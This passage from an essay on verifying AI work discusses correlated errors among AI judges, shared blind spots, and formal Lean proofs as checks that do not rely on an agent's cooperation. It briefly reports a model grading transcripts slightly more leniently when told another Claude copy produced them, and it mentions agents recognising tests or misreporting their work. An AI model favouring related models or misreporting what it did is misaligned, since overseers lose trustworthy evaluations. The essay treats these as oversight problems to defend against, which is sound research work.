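Changing the type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, at grading work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, even with each vendor's more advanced version. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was similar training, unclear criteria or something else, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting, similarly argues that changing providers does not restore diversity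 if the models have the same biases.

Models may also grade related models too leniently. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, the model was more lenient if told that another copy of Claude had produced them, but only by 0.1 points out of 10. Shared blind spots are probably a larger problem. In part of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, an AI tool described the model's activations, a Claude-based investigator read the descriptions, and Claude grouped the investigator's findings. People reviewed the groups, but a weakness common to Claude models could have affected every earlier step.

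People who work separately can make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with student programmers. IEEE's forms of independence were never meant to solve this problem completely, and they help even less with AI judges, because a second model may come from another company with its own managers and budget but have learned from much of the same text. If both models miss the same defects, the formula for estimating undiscovered defects from two checkers' lists would also give too low a number.

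Measuring the overlap directly works better. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with known correct answers to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that several judges share. Evaluators can then choose a voting method before judging new work. Such examples are difficult to produce for the hardest tasks, as the physics problems showed. Evaluators can also add a check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as running the code or having a specialist work the problem by hand.

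### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics offers a way to check work without understanding how its author found it. The author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. An AI agent may need days and a lot of computing power to find the proof, but the program can check it mechanically.

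The kernel, the part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid, is small enough for specialists to examine closely. Other people can write a second kernel from scratch and check the same proof with it, which is a good way to follow IEEE's rule on shared tools.

The checker rejects a false step no matter who wrote it, even if the agent recognised a test or described its work dishonestly. It therefore does not need the agent's activations, reasoning or cooperation. The government checkers all lacked this advantage because they needed something from the contractor that they could not easily confirm.

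AI agents already produce such proofs for major results. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, among the open problems that agents have solved. OpenAI released a formal proof for it in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. After Andrew Wiles announced the original proof in 1993, a referee found a serious gap that took about a year to repair.

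People still have to validate the statement that the program has checked. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If someone left out the word "positive", the statement would be false, because 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and the failure to find a proof might reveal the mistake. But if someone mistakenly required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, the statement would be trivially true because no such n exists, and the program would accept a very short proof of it.

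Definitions can cause less obvious trouble. In Lean, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but they can make a formula mean something different from the same formula in a textbook. A reader also has to check which axioms the proof relies on, which Lean can list. The statement of Fermat's theorem fits on one line, but for Navier–Stokes, specialists also have to read the definitions of a fluid's motion and of what it means for a solution to break down.

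Formal proof is therefore an unusually strong form of verification, but people still have to do the validation. Before the 1992 Intelsat rescue, someone trying to prove that the Shuttle's rendezvous software met its requirements would probably have succeeded, even though one of the requirements was wrong.

The method also needs a claim that can be stated mathematically. Programmers can prove that a piece of code never reads outside its assigned memory, or that two versions of a calculation always give the same answer. But there is no agreed mathematical definition of misleading a user, so nobody can prove that an agent won't do it. For code and mathematics, a buyer could require an agent to supply a proof with its work. Specialists could then spend their time checking the statement being proved, which is usually much shorter than the proof.
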